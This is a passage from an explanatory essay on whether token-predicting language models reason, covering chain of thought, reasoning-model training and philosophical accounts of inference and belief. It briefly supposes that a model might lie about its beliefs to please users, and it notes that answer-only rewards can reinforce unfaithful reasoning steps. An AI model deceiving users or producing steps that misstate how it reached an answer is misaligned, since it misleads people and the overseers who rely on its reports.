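# Can a language model that predicts tokens reason?

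## How a next-token predictor comes to write out steps

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. ChatGPT and Claude both run on such models. Since 2024 developers have also trained these models to write out intermediate steps before they answer, as a pupil shows the working in a sum, and they market the results as "reasoning models". Their abilities are considerable. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* reports that in May 2026 a model from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, solved a famous open problem in mathematics. Philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers still disagree about whether the models reason. The disagreement is partly about what the word means and partly about how the models work. The basic process is simple enough to follow through a single sum.

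### One token at a time

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary; digits and symbols count too. Its core is a neural network, in effect a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Given the text so far, the network assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

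A forward pass is one run of the network over the text so far. Nearly all current language models use a design called the transformer. In each pass, a transformer turns every token into a list of numbers, called a vector, and sends the vectors through a fixed number of layers. In every layer, a mechanism called attention lets the vector at one position draw information from earlier positions. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) gives the example "The student chose the class because it was easy", where attention allows the network to connect "it" with "class". After the last layer, the network uses the vector at the last position to compute the probabilities for the next token.

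A list of probabilities is not yet text, so a small piece of ordinary software picks a token from it. The software can always take the most probable one, which engineers call greedy decoding, or it can draw at random according to the probabilities, which is why the same question can bring two different answers from the same model. It then appends the chosen token to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. The loop goes on until the token it picks is a special one that marks the end. Every essay, line of code or proof from a language model comes out of this loop. (In practice the software stores the network's intermediate numbers for earlier tokens so as not to compute them afresh each time. That saves work and leaves the result the same.)

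### The sum 27 × 14

Take the sum 27 × 14, and treat each number and each symbol as one token, though real vocabularies may cut them up differently. The network reads

27 × 14 =

and the software has to pick what comes next. Suppose it picks "378". Then whatever multiplying went on went on inside a single forward pass, in the same number of layers that the network spends on completing "To be or not to". The most probable token might also have been a near miss, such as 368, and the model would have printed that with no sign that anything was amiss.

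Now suppose the software picks "27" instead. The text has begun to turn into a worked solution, and the loop carries on from there. Leaving out the passes that only copy a number or add a symbol, it goes like this:

| The network reads | Next token |
|---|---|
| 27 × 14 = 27 × 10 + 27 × 4 = | 270 |
| 27 × 14 = 27 × 10 + 27 × 4 = 270 + | 108 |
| 27 × 14 = 27 × 10 + 27 × 4 = 270 + 108 = | 378 |

The network now takes thirteen passes to produce the answer instead of one. By the last pass, the hard part of the calculation is done, because 270 and 108 are already in the input and the network can add them to get 378. The tokens between the question and the answer are called intermediate tokens, a chain of thought, or a reasoning trace.

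The network processes its own output the same way it processes the user's question. If the software had drawn 280 at the first row of the table, 280 would have become part of the text, and 388 would have become a likely answer. But the original question is also still in the input at the last pass, so the network doesn't have to add 270 and 108. It could, in principle, get 378 directly from "27 × 14" and ignore everything in between. The loop makes the steps available to the network, but it takes experiments to find out whether the network uses them.

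Some newer designs do more computation within each pass. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model*, described reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which sends tokens through some of its layers several times before it produces any output. Sebastian Raschka, who writes technical guides to language models, thought this highly likely but noted that OpenAI had not confirmed it. A looped network still adds one token at a time, and Raschka pointed out that it can still write out a chain of thought.

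### What developers specify and what they leave to the optimiser

How the model continued "27 × 14 =" depended on which token was probable, and the probabilities depend on the weights. Training sets the weights, usually in stages.

In pretraining, the first stage, developers choose the architecture, the vocabulary, a body of text that often runs to trillions of words, and a measure of error called the loss. For each token in the text, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to that token. If a web page contains "27 × 14 = 378" and the network gave "378" a probability of 0.01, the loss at that point is about 4.6; at a probability of 0.5 it would be about 0.7. An algorithm called the optimiser adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this over an enormous number of examples. The developers don't write a rule for multiplication or choose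 which method the network learns. The weights may come to hold a memorised table, a rough sense of magnitude or something like the school method, and someone has to study the trained network to find out which.

Pretraining produces a base model, which Millière and Buckner call "a highly capable but hardly useful completion engine". Given "27 × 14 =", a base model may well continue with the answer. It may also go on to 27 × 15, because such problems often appear on worksheets.

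Developers then continue training the base model on prompts paired with the kind of response they want. If the example responses work through sums line by line, the model becomes likely to do the same. Most developers also have people rank the model's responses, then train it to favour the kind people preferred.

To make a reasoning model, developers train a language model further on checked answers, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). For example, the model produces many attempts at 27 × 14, a program compares each final number with 378, and the optimiser makes the tokens of the successful attempts more probable. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a method of this type for its model R1 in 2025. Developers choose the problems, the checking program and the permitted length. In the simplest version, they don't specify what the model should write between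 the question and the answer. An attempt that includes the incorrect sum "270 + 98 = 378" earns the same reward as one that includes the correct sum "270 + 108 = 378", because the program checks only the final number.

Companies publish little about how they mix these ingredients. Anthropic describes the same general order for its Claude Sonnet 5.5 of September 2026, with pretraining on large and diverse datasets followed by further training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has only a short paragraph on the method, which states that reinforcement learning teaches OpenAI's models to produce a long chain of thought before they respond.

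### From scratchpads to reasoning models

Researchers had trained networks to write worked solutions in ordinary language since at least 2017, before reasoning models existed. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) explained why this should help. Language models of the time could write simple programs but struggled to add long numbers, which the researchers attributed partly to the model having to do the whole task in one forward pass, however hard it was. They changed the task rather than the network's design. For 29 + 57, their training text worked through the school method digit by digit, including the carries, in a stretch of text they called a scratchpad, before giving the answer, 86.

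Nye and colleagues trained models on sums of up to eight digits and tested them on nine and ten. Models without a scratchpad failed completely on the longer sums, while models with one did better the larger they were. When evaluating polynomials, models fine-tuned with a scratchpad got 50.7% of answers right, compared with 31.8% without one. People had chosen the steps in these experiments, and the addition models learned a procedure that the researchers had written out in full.

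In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) got a similar effect without changing the model's weights. They wrote eight short problems with worked solutions and placed them before the question. In one, a man with five tennis balls buys two more cans of three balls each. After eight worked solutions, the most likely continuation is a ninth. Similarly, putting "31 × 12 = 310 + 62 = 372" and a few more like it before "27 × 14 =" would make the model less likely to output "378" immediately and more likely to start a worked sum.

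On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, Google's PaLM model went from about 18% correct to about 57% with this method. The benefit appeared only in models with around 100 billion weights or more, and smaller models wrote steps that were fluent but illogical. Wei and colleagues also read fifty solutions in which another Google model, LaMDA, had reached the right answer, and found the steps sound in all but two. This is good evidence that sound steps and right answers go together, but weaker evidence about what went on in the network. Wei and colleagues said that fully characterising the computation behind an answer remained an open question.

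A few months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) showed in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that the examples weren't necessary. They added the sentence "Let's think step by step" after the question and let the model write. They then fed the model's text back to it, followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and took the next number as its answer. With one of OpenAI's models, accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on a set of arithmetic problems called MultiArith, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. The sentence did not consistently improve accuracy on commonsense questions. OpenAI had already tuned the model to follow instructions, so the result doesn't show what next-token training alone would have produced. It does show that the model could already write useful steps but often didn't without the added sentence.

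Researchers sometimes distinguish scratchpads from chains of thought. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) treats a scratchpad as a workspace that stores results for later use, while a chain of thought only lists them in sequence. The network processes the two in much the same way, because both are text that it reads on its next pass.

OpenAI's o1, announced on 12 September 2024, wrote out steps without being asked, because reinforcement learning had trained it to. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, suggested thinking of it as a specialised extension of the "think step by step" prompt. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that on the 2024 AIME, an exam for strong American school mathematicians, the company's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average and o1 solved 74% with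 a single attempt at each. Accuracy rose with both the amount of reinforcement learning and the amount of computing o1 used on each question. OpenAI kept the raw steps from users and showed them a summary written by a model.

The same scheme holds for the models in use now. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for programmers, gives a range of a few hundred to tens of thousands of intermediate tokens per problem. Customers pay for these tokens without seeing them, and on some models can set the effort from "none" to "xhigh". Raschka illustrates the process with a model asked for two numbers with sum 10 and product 21. It tries 5 and 5, finds that the product is 25, goes back, and settles on 3 and 7. In November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released new versions of their models, GPT-6.2 Astra (*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*) and Claude Fable 5.2 (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic debuts updated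 Claude Fable and Mythos models*).

### Three questions and three views

The terms "reasoning model" and "chain of thought" assume that a language model reasons or thinks. The computer scientist Drew McDermott criticized this kind of naming in 1976, in a passage that Quanta Magazine reprints. He complained that programmers who name a piece of code UNDERSTAND beg the question of whether it understands anything, and he advised them to call it G0034 and then see whether they could convince anyone that it does. The names may be accurate, but they are not evidence that the model reasons.

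The names leave at least three questions open: whether the system reasons, whether its designers built the ability in or it emerged from training that did not aim at it, and whether the written steps describe the computation that produced the answer.

People who write about these models often answer two questions at once. Wei and colleagues wrote that "reasoning abilities emerge naturally" in large enough models, which is a claim about both what the ability is and where it came from. OpenAI wrote that the hidden steps let it "read the mind" of o1, but only if the steps are faithful and legible. Faithfulness usually means the degree to which written steps report what actually produced the answer.

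Why a schoolchild writes out steps, whether those steps record how she got her answer, and whether she can reason are separate questions. She may split 27 × 14 into 270 and 108 because a teacher drilled her in it, but the drilling does not show that she does not reason. She may instead remember that the answer is 378 and write the two products underneath because the teacher wants to see working. Those steps are correct but do not record how she got the answer, and they do not show that she cannot reason either. Each of these questions also needs its own evidence when asked about a language model.

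People hold three competing views on whether a language model reasons. The first is that reasoning requires a thinker who sees that the premises support the conclusion and draws the conclusion for that reason. The second is that a language model only predicts likely text, including its written steps, which are the sort of text that usually comes before a right answer. The third is that reasoning depends on what a system does, so a network that gets from question to answer by the right kind of process reasons, whatever its makers trained it to predict.

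## The view that reasoning needs a thinker who sees why the conclusion follows

A woman wakes up and recalls that it rained in the night. She knows that if it rained, the streets are wet, so she concludes that they are wet. The philosopher Paul Boghossian uses a case like this in *What is inference?* (2012) to ask what drawing a conclusion consists in. The woman's belief about the rain clearly helps to cause her belief about the streets, but Boghossian thinks that inference takes more than causation. He describes a habitual depressive who, whenever he thinks that he is having fun, goes on to think that there is so much suffering in the world. The first thought causes the second because of what the first is about. Yet the man hasn't inferred anything, because he doesn't regard his own fun as evidence that people suffer.

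We can see the difference when a premise turns out to be false. If the woman learns that the rain fell on another town, she loses her reason for thinking the streets are wet. If the depressive learns that he wasn't having fun, his opinion about suffering is just as well supported as before.

Boghossian adapted the missing element from the German logician Gottlob Frege, who held that to infer is to judge something true because one recognises that other truths justify it. This is slightly too narrow, since people also reason from false premises and draw conclusions that don't follow. Boghossian therefore replaced "recognising" with "taking", which can be mistaken. Under his taking condition, a person who infers takes the premises to support the conclusion and draws the conclusion because of that.

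McHugh and Way (2016), in *Against the Taking Condition*, point out that the condition is demanding. Taking premises to support a conclusion means representing them as supporting it, which is more than treating them as if they do. Someone who sits down on a chair treats it as strong enough to hold her, usually without thinking about its strength. Similarly, a network that reliably gets 378 from 270 and 108 treats the two numbers as supporting the answer. To meet the taking condition, it would also have to represent them as supporting the answer, and that representation would have to help produce the answer.

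### Why Boghossian leaves machines out

People apply the word "inference" to a mathematician's proof, a child's guess in hide and seek, a bird's response to a predator, the visual system's construction of a 3D scene, and the running of a program. In *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, Boghossian (2018) asks which of these belong together for someone interested in rationality. He picks out three features: the thinker makes one belief her basis for another, the basis can be good or bad, and other people can hold her responsible for how well she reasoned. Digestion can also go well or badly, but nobody blames a person for digesting badly, because she doesn't control it.

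By this test, adults and children infer, but animals, the visual system and machines don't. Adults do say to a child, "you mustn't jump to conclusions like that." But Boghossian writes that people don't hold machines responsible for their reasoning, and at best might blame the designers, builders or users.

Boghossian stipulates that he is interested in this notion, and he allows that a less demanding one may fit what people call inference in animals and machines. So his verdict on machines depends partly on which notion he chose to study. It also depends on our practice of blaming people for bad reasoning, which could change. Chatbots wouldn't become reasoners just because people began to blame them for sloppy arguments. His argument therefore has to rely on what he thinks justifies the blame, which is that the reasoner controls the step and takes the premises to support the conclusion.

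### The tortoise's regress

The best-known trouble for this idea is older than Boghossian's paper. Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), has the two characters discuss a short argument from Euclid:

- (A) Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- (Z) The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

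The Tortoise accepts A and B but doesn't yet accept that Z follows. Achilles asks him to grant a further statement, C: if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants it, but now there are three premises, and he hasn't accepted that Z follows from all three. So Achilles needs D: if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Some months later, the Tortoise has counted a thousand and one steps and expects several million more.

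The taking condition seems to put every reasoner in Achilles' position. Suppose taking is a belief, so the woman with the boots believes that her premises support her conclusion. To use that belief, she has to infer the conclusion from it and the premises. The taking condition then requires another taking for this new inference.

A similar regress threatens to arise over how the thinker formed the belief that her premises support her conclusion. McHugh and Way describe a detective who believes that fingerprints on a weapon support the conclusion that the butler did it. He would ordinarily infer this from a general principle about fingerprints, and that inference would also require him to take its premises to support its conclusion.

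Boghossian once thought these problems could not be solved, but later came to think he could solve both. He now holds that the most basic takings are intuitions. A thinker has the vivid impression, which she doesn't infer from anything, that whenever premises like these are true, the conclusion must be true. To explain how an intuition can lead to a conclusion without a further inference, he compares it to a tennis player's intention to play a backhand if the ball comes to his left and a forehand if it comes to his right. The intention guides his stroke without any inference.

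Smithies (2023), in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, doubts the comparison with the tennis player. The player hits a backhand because he believes that the ball is coming to his left. His intention and belief produce the stroke together, in the form of an inference: if the ball comes left, I'll hit a backhand; it is coming left; so I'll hit a backhand now. Boghossian could reply that this isn't an inference because the player doesn't take anything to support a conclusion, but that reply assumes the taking condition, which is what's in dispute. Smithies claims to have shown only that the tennis player isn't a clear case of guidance without inference, not that such guidance is impossible.

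Treating takings as intuitions makes it hard to explain what is wrong with some bad reasoning. Markos Valaris imagines a man, Tom, who believes that certain spots on a face are the mark of a demon and that anyone so marked will soon die. Tom sees the spots on Bob and concludes that Bob will soon die. The spots are in fact a sign of advanced disease, so they do support the conclusion. Tom has still reasoned badly, and the natural explanation is that he had no good grounds for taking the spots as evidence. But people don't assess impressions as rational or irrational in the way they assess beliefs, so that explanation is hard to give if Tom's taking is an intuition. It is available if his taking is a belief, but treating takings as beliefs starts the regress that intuitions may stop.

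Valaris, in *What Reasoning Might Be*, keeps the taking condition and tries to block the regress. On his account, to believe something is to rule out the possibilities in which it is false. Alma, who is playing poker, knows that she holds the ace of hearts. She hasn't yet ruled out that her opponent Beth has four aces, because she hasn't considered it. When she does, she sees at once that Beth can't have four aces if she herself has one. In seeing this, she rules out every case in which she holds the ace and Beth holds four. She had already ruled out the cases in which she doesn't hold the ace, so no case remains in which Beth has four aces, and on Valaris's account Alma now believes that Beth doesn't. Seeing that the conclusion follows and coming to believe it are a single act for Alma, so there is no further step for the Tortoise to question.

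This is probably the best answer to the regress, but it changes the condition. Boghossian holds that the taking helps to explain why the thinker draws the conclusion, while Valaris holds that taking the conclusion to follow just is drawing it, so the taking can't be a separate cause. Valaris's version requires less than Boghossian's, since Alma doesn't need to have any thought about premises or support, but she must still understand statements about the world and have beliefs about it.

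Wright (2012), commenting on Boghossian's paper, took the shorter way out and said that philosophers should drop the condition.

### Whether inference needs the condition

Despite these problems, the condition might still be worth accepting if nothing else could explain what it explains. McHugh and Way examine the arguments for it and find that simpler explanations work equally well.

Something is badly wrong with saying, "My horoscope promised great things, so I'll pass the test, but my horoscope is no evidence that I'll pass." A defender of the taking condition can say that the speaker contradicts herself, because her inference already involves believing that the horoscope is evidence. McHugh and Way reply that she is going wrong by her own standards, which is irrational even if she doesn't contradict herself. They compare "It will rain, but I have no reason to believe it", which is just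 as odd. It would be a mistake to explain that oddity by saying that every belief comes with a second belief that there are reasons for it, because the second belief would then need a third. Hlobil (2014), in *Against Boghossian, Wright and Broome on inference*, proposes that a theory of inference should have to explain this kind of oddity but should not have to include the taking condition.

Boghossian also observes that nobody can infer Fermat's last theorem directly from the basic axioms of arithmetic, although it follows from them. He says this is because nobody can directly take the axioms to support the theorem. McHugh and Way reply that this doesn't solve the puzzle, because one can equally ask why nobody can directly take the axioms to support it.

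Smithies extends the example of the depressive, which makes the condition attractive in the first place. Suppose the man does, absurdly, take his fun to support the conclusion that the world is full of suffering, and that this taking triggers the thought of suffering by mere association, just as it might have triggered the thought that he is the King of Spain. He now has the premise, the taking and the conclusion, each causing the next, but he still hasn't inferred anything. The taking has to cause the conclusion in the right way, and the condition doesn't specify what that way is. Boghossian admits this in a footnote. But if he may leave "in the right way" unexplained, his opponents may do the same and say that in an inference the premises cause the conclusion in the right way, with no taking in between.

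These arguments don't remove all standards for inference. McHugh and Way accept that a person who infers one thing from another is committed to the first supporting the second, because her inference is defensible only if that support exists. She can be committed to this without ever thinking about it, just as people are committed to many consequences of their beliefs that they have never considered.

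### Commitments, and a model that takes something back

The American philosopher Robert Brandom based an account of language on commitments of this sort, most fully in *Making It Explicit* (1994). For Brandom, making a claim is a move in a social practice of giving and asking for reasons. A speaker who says that the streets are wet commits herself to what follows from it, for example that they are not dry. She must also give reasons if someone properly challenges her, and withdraw the claim if she can't. The other speakers keep track of her commitments and of what she has a right to say. A parrot that squawks "red" whenever it sees something red makes no claim, because for the parrot nothing follows from the squawk, not even that the thing has a colour.

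This standard is still demanding, but it concerns public conduct, which is easier to compare with what a language model does. Suppose a model works out 27 × 14, writes 280 for 27 × 10 and ends with 388. The user objects that 27 × 10 is 270. The model writes that the first product was wrong and that the answer is 378. In the written exchange, the model does what Brandom asks of a speaker when it withdraws the challenged claim and gives a corrected one with a reason.

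One retraction is weak evidence, though. If the model would also have withdrawn a correct 378 when the user objected without giving a reason, then its retractions depend on the user's displeasure and not on the arithmetic. The model also has to withdraw any conclusions it drew from 388, such as the price of a delivery, or it hasn't really given up 388.

A person's commitments also last from one conversation to the next. A colleague who withdraws a claim on Monday and repeats it on Tuesday owes people an explanation. When a language model starts a new conversation, its input has no trace of Monday's exchange, and its weights are the same as before. Software that stores notes between conversations would narrow this gap but not fully close it, because the notes would have to govern what the model later claims.

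The philosopher Grace Helton argues that a creature believes something only if it ought to give up the belief when faced with strong counter-evidence, and that it ought to do so only if it can. A model whose weights are fixed after training seems unable to do this, so by this argument it would have no beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, reply that a model can adjust to evidence within a conversation, because the evidence becomes part of the text it processes. They cite work in which GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, adapted to the examples in its prompt much as an ideal statistical learner would. They grant that Helton's argument may still count against standing beliefs, which are stored in the weights, but not against passing ones.

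Within a conversation, a model that retracts a claim for good reasons and follows the correction through does much of what Brandom's account requires. It is harder to say whether the model thereby takes on a commitment. For Brandom, that depends partly on how the other speakers treat the model, and partly on whether it can keep track of their commitments as they keep track of its own. His account leaves more room than Boghossian's for a machine to count as reasoning, but an apology for a mistake isn't enough to qualify.

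### Whether language models have beliefs

Under the demanding standard, reasoning means revising one's attitudes, such as beliefs and intentions, on the basis of other attitudes. The argument against language models is that they have no beliefs or intentions, and so don't reason. Millière and Buckner note that this conclusion follows straightforwardly if both premises are true. Evidence about the models can bear only on the second premise, that they lack beliefs and intentions.

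Goldstein and Levinstein hold that a believer needs internal states that represent the world and fairly stable dispositions to act on them. They think the evidence for representation in language models is strong, because some internal states carry information about things outside the text, and when researchers alter those states, the output changes accordingly. They leave open whether the models have stable dispositions.

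A small change in the wording of a question can greatly change a model's answer. Goldstein and Levinstein consider this potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs. If a woman believes that a bridge is unsafe, that one belief explains why she avoids it, warns her children about it and calls it unsafe however the question is worded. If a model calls the bridge unsafe under one wording and safe under another, no single belief explains both answers.

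They sketch two replies. One is that each conversation produces a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, so the agent playing chess today has no interest in the poetry that another wrote yesterday. This works well enough for chess and poetry but less well for the bridge, where two rewordings would produce two agents with opposite beliefs. Each belief would explain little beyond the answer that led someone to attribute it.

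The other reply is that the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and that its answers vary because it sometimes lies about what it believes. A merit of this reply is that researchers could test it. If it is right, something inside the network should stay the same while the answers change.

Researchers have not yet found a reliable way to look for beliefs inside a language model. A common tool is the probe, a small program that they train to detect some property from a network's internal numbers. Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested probes that others had trained to tell true statements from false ones. Millière and Buckner report that these probes did worse than chance on the negations of the same statements, so they were not detecting truth. Herrmann and Levinstein have proposed four requirements for calling an internal state a belief. It should track the truth, be consistent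 with the model's other states, be readable by the same method across different subjects, and guide what the model writes. Current methods don't meet that standard. This counts against the probes more than against the models, because an unreliable probe could miss a belief even if the model had one.

The probabilities that a model assigns to tokens don't settle whether it sees why a conclusion follows either. Millière and Buckner describe a "bridging problem" between the probability of a piece of text and confidence in the claim it expresses. If a model gives "378" a probability of 0.9 after "27 × 14 =", that measures how likely the token is to come next. If the same problem came at the end of a worksheet full of wrong answers, a good predictor might well give "378" a lower probability, even though it is still the correct answer.

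The best case for belief comes from agents, which are language models that can use tools such as code editors and web browsers. Goldstein and Levinstein point to coding agents that write a plan, carry it out over many files, run tests and revise the plan when a test fails. A natural explanation is that the agent believed the code would work, found that it didn't, and changed its mind. But Goldstein and Levinstein also note that users supply these agents' goals, that the agents start each session with no memory of the last, and that their behaviour comes from a mix of training and instructions with no clear order among them. They conclude that whether agents have beliefs is an open question.

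Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that a system that answers questions must have the beliefs that answering presupposes. David Chalmers suggests looking for states that resemble beliefs in some respects, without insisting on the human kind. No one has yet proved that models have beliefs or that they lack them, so the short argument doesn't establish that models can't reason. Finding beliefs wouldn't be enough to satisfy Boghossian, because the depressive has plenty of beliefs, and one regularly causes another, but Boghossian doesn't count this as reasoning.

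### Sleepers, toddlers and apes

Cases that have nothing to do with computers challenge the other premise, that reasoning needs attitudes and a thinker who appreciates how they bear on each other. In an example from Smithies, you are planning a bike ride with a friend, and rain is forecast. You go to bed wondering how your friend will react and wake up knowing that the ride is off. You must have worked it out from what you know about your friend, but you weren't conscious of any step. Similarly, a toddler hears the front door open and says "Dada!", and a dog hears it and fetches a ball. Both seem to know who is there, and it is hard to see how they could know it except by inference, but neither is likely to have a concept of one thing supporting another.

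Boghossian gives two answers to the adult cases. A familiar conclusion may be an intuition caused by earlier beliefs. Or the taking may be tacit, like the rules for operating a phone, which people first learn explicitly and later follow without thinking about them. Smithies objects to the first answer that you know the ride is off only because you also know how your friend behaves, so this knowledge is evidence for your conclusion and not just a cause of it. As for the second, a tacit taking looks like a belief that one isn't currently thinking about, so it needs justifying like any other belief, and the regress returns. On toddlers and animals, Boghossian relies on the fact that nobody holds animals responsible for their reasoning. Smithies replies that nobody holds a toddler responsible for her actions either, yet she still acts for reasons.

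In *The Study of Inference in Philosophy and Comparative Psychology*, Giacomo Melis (2026) describes experiments with great apes. An ape sees two empty cups. The experimenter hides them behind a screen, and the ape watches a reward go behind it but can't see which cup the reward goes into. The experimenter then removes the screen and shows that one cup is empty. Many apes immediately choose the other cup without checking it. A person follows the same pattern when she thinks that her keys are in her bag or her jacket, learns that they aren't in the jacket, and concludes that they must be in the bag. Melis leaves open whether the apes reason by logic or by updating something more like a mental picture.

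He thinks that without something like the taking condition, inference risks becoming something that merely happens to a creature. So instead of rejecting the condition, he proposes a two-part kind of taking that an animal could manage.

The first is a disposition to form conclusions that fit the evidence. In an example Melis adapts, a football fan who hates Real Madrid learns that Barcelona won and concludes that Real lost. The two teams were playing each other, so Barcelona's win is an excellent reason to conclude this. But the fan would have reached the same conclusion from almost any news, so she isn't responding to that reason. A creature that responds to reasons doesn't draw the same conclusion from random premises, and it gives up the conclusion when it no longer accepts a premise, unless it has other grounds.

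The second part is a feeling of being right or unsure. In one type of experiment, animals earn a reward for correctly classifying a pattern on a screen as dense or sparse, and get a time-out for a mistake. When they can also skip a trial without penalty, they tend to skip the borderline ones. Melis takes this as a sign that they feel uncertain, and suggests that a similar feeling accompanies the step from premises to conclusion and encourages or discourages it. Because this feeling isn't a belief that the premises support the conclusion, it needs no further support and doesn't start the Tortoise's regress.

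If Melis is right, Boghossian's standard is too high for reasoning in general, so a language model's failure to meet it leaves open whether the model can reason. Researchers can test a model for the football fan's fault by changing the premises and seeing whether the conclusion changes as it should. Melis explains the animals' skipping of trials by a feeling of uncertainty. Developers could train a model to skip a question when it assigns a low probability to every available answer, but those probabilities and the training would be enough to explain the skipping.

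## The view that the model only predicts likely text

Some researchers explain everything a language model writes, including its worked solutions, by its training and the probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens. On this view, calling the process "reasoning" adds nothing to the explanation.

### The stochastic parrot

The best-known slogan for this view is that a language model is a "stochastic parrot", where "stochastic" means that chance plays a part. The phrase comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), which mostly warns about the environmental harm of ever larger models and the prejudices in text from the web. The paper also describes a language model as a system that haphazardly stitches together bits of language from its training data, according to how such bits tend to combine, "without any reference to meaning".

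Bender and colleagues argue that a language pairs forms, such as the written word "rain", with meanings, and that the training data contains only the forms. In their view, readers supply the meanings, because people understand one another by working out what a speaker believes and intends, and they can't help doing the same with a machine's text. When other researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a prompt about a Russian mercenary group, it produced a detailed career for the group's leader, with dates, commands and a seat in parliament. According to Bender and colleagues, there was no intention to inform the reader behind this text, although it reads as if there was.

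That was in 2021, before reasoning models existed. People now often use the phrase to mean that models repeat memorised text, though Millière and Buckner point out that the original worry was about meaning. That worry also differs from the claim that models only predict tokens. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber note in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) that a device that predicts words might in principle also be sensitive to what they mean, and that real parrots mimic sounds rather than predict words.

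A model might be able to reason even if it has no access to meaning. Logicians designed formal rules so that people could apply them without knowing what the sentences were about. Q follows from "if P then Q" and "P" whatever P and Q mean, and a program that checks proofs uses only the form of the statements. The parrot argument therefore counts against reasoning only if models combine words "haphazardly", as it claims. To establish that, a critic has to show that the patterns a model follows aren't logical ones.

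### Højer's Markov kernel

Højer (2025) tries to show this in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*. He collects definitions of reasoning and finds that most come down to thinking about something in a logical and systematic way. He complains that researchers say a language model "reasons" if its output is written out as steps. To find out whether the system that produces the steps is itself logical and systematic, he describes it in minimal mathematical terms.

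A Markov chain is a process that moves from state to state by chance, with probabilities that depend only on the present state. In snakes and ladders, for example, where a counter goes next depends on its square and the dice, not on earlier throws. For a language model, the state is the text in its context window, the longest stretch of text the network can read at once. From the state "27 × 14 =", the model may move to "27 × 14 = 378" or to "27 × 14 = 27". Earlier tokens affect the next move only because they are part of the present state.

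*Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) proves that this description fits any model that generates text token by token, whatever is inside it. The paper's smallest example has two tokens, 0 and 1, and a context window of three tokens. There are only 14 possible texts, so the full table of probabilities fits on a page. For GPT-3, the table would have about 10^9632 non-zero entries, while GPT-3's training text had about 5 × 10^11 tokens. The network can't be storing such a table, so it has to compute the probabilities for each text as it comes, unlike the machine imagined by the philosopher Ned Block, which finds every reply in a giant database.

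The function that the table would list is called a Markov kernel:

κ: X → Δ(V)

Here X is the set of all texts that fit in the window, V is the vocabulary, and Δ(V) is the set of all ways to spread probability over V. The expression κ(y | x) is the probability that y follows the text x. On this description, a language model applies κ repeatedly.

Højer then asks what it would take for κ to respect logic, and states two conditions. Under transformation invariance, rewording a text without changing its logic should barely change the predictions. For every such rewording t:

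TV(κ(· | x), κ(· | t(x))) ≤ ε

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of tokens. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

Inferential invariance concerns a rule of logic such as modus ponens, which leads from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q". Whenever y follows from x by the rule, the model should be nearly certain to continue with y, and rewording shouldn't change that:

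κ(y | x) ≥ 1 − δ

So ε measures how much irrelevant changes affect the model, and δ measures how far it falls short of the rule. Here is modus ponens in two wordings, with invented probabilities:

| Text so far | "wet" | "dry" | All other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| If it rained, the streets are wet. It rained. So the streets are | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| The streets are wet if it rained. It rained. So the streets are | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

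The rows differ most for "wet", by 0.07, so the model meets the first condition if we allow an ε of 0.07. It falls short of certainty by 0.03 in one wording and 0.10 in the other, so it meets the second condition only if we allow a δ of at least 0.10.

A model can pass the first condition and fail the second. Suppose the premise is "If it rained, the streets are dry." Modus ponens then leads to "dry", even though that is odd. A model that gave "wet" a probability of 0.95 in both wordings would be consistent but wrong both times, because its answer would reflect what streets are usually like after rain rather than the premises.

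The second condition is too strict as it stands. Take the text "If it rained, the streets are wet. If it rained, the match is off. It rained. So". Two conclusions follow by modus ponens, and they can't both have a probability close to 1, so even a perfect logician would fail it. The condition works only where the text supports a single conclusion, though adding up the probabilities of all the valid conclusions could repair it.

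Højer's conclusion doesn't depend on how well a model scores. Training fits the model to a body of text, and nothing in the training objective requires its output to be logical. If the arguments in the text mostly follow modus ponens, the model will mostly follow it too, but he regards this as a by-product of the data, with no guarantee that it will hold for the next input. He thinks even good scores would show only that the kernel is stable. He therefore proposes to replace the word "reasoning" with "inference", in the statistician's sense of generalising from a sample, which in machine learning usually means prediction. This sense, which applies even to a spam filter, is almost the opposite of Boghossian's.

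He acknowledges that a transformer computes its probabilities through many layers of complicated operations, which might make it a different kind of thing from a textbook Markov model. He replies that earlier researchers proved that a neural network for representing words was in effect factorising a table of how often words occur together, so a network that looks mysterious may be doing something statistically simple. But that proof was about a much simpler network and doesn't carry over to transformers.

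### Approximate retrieval

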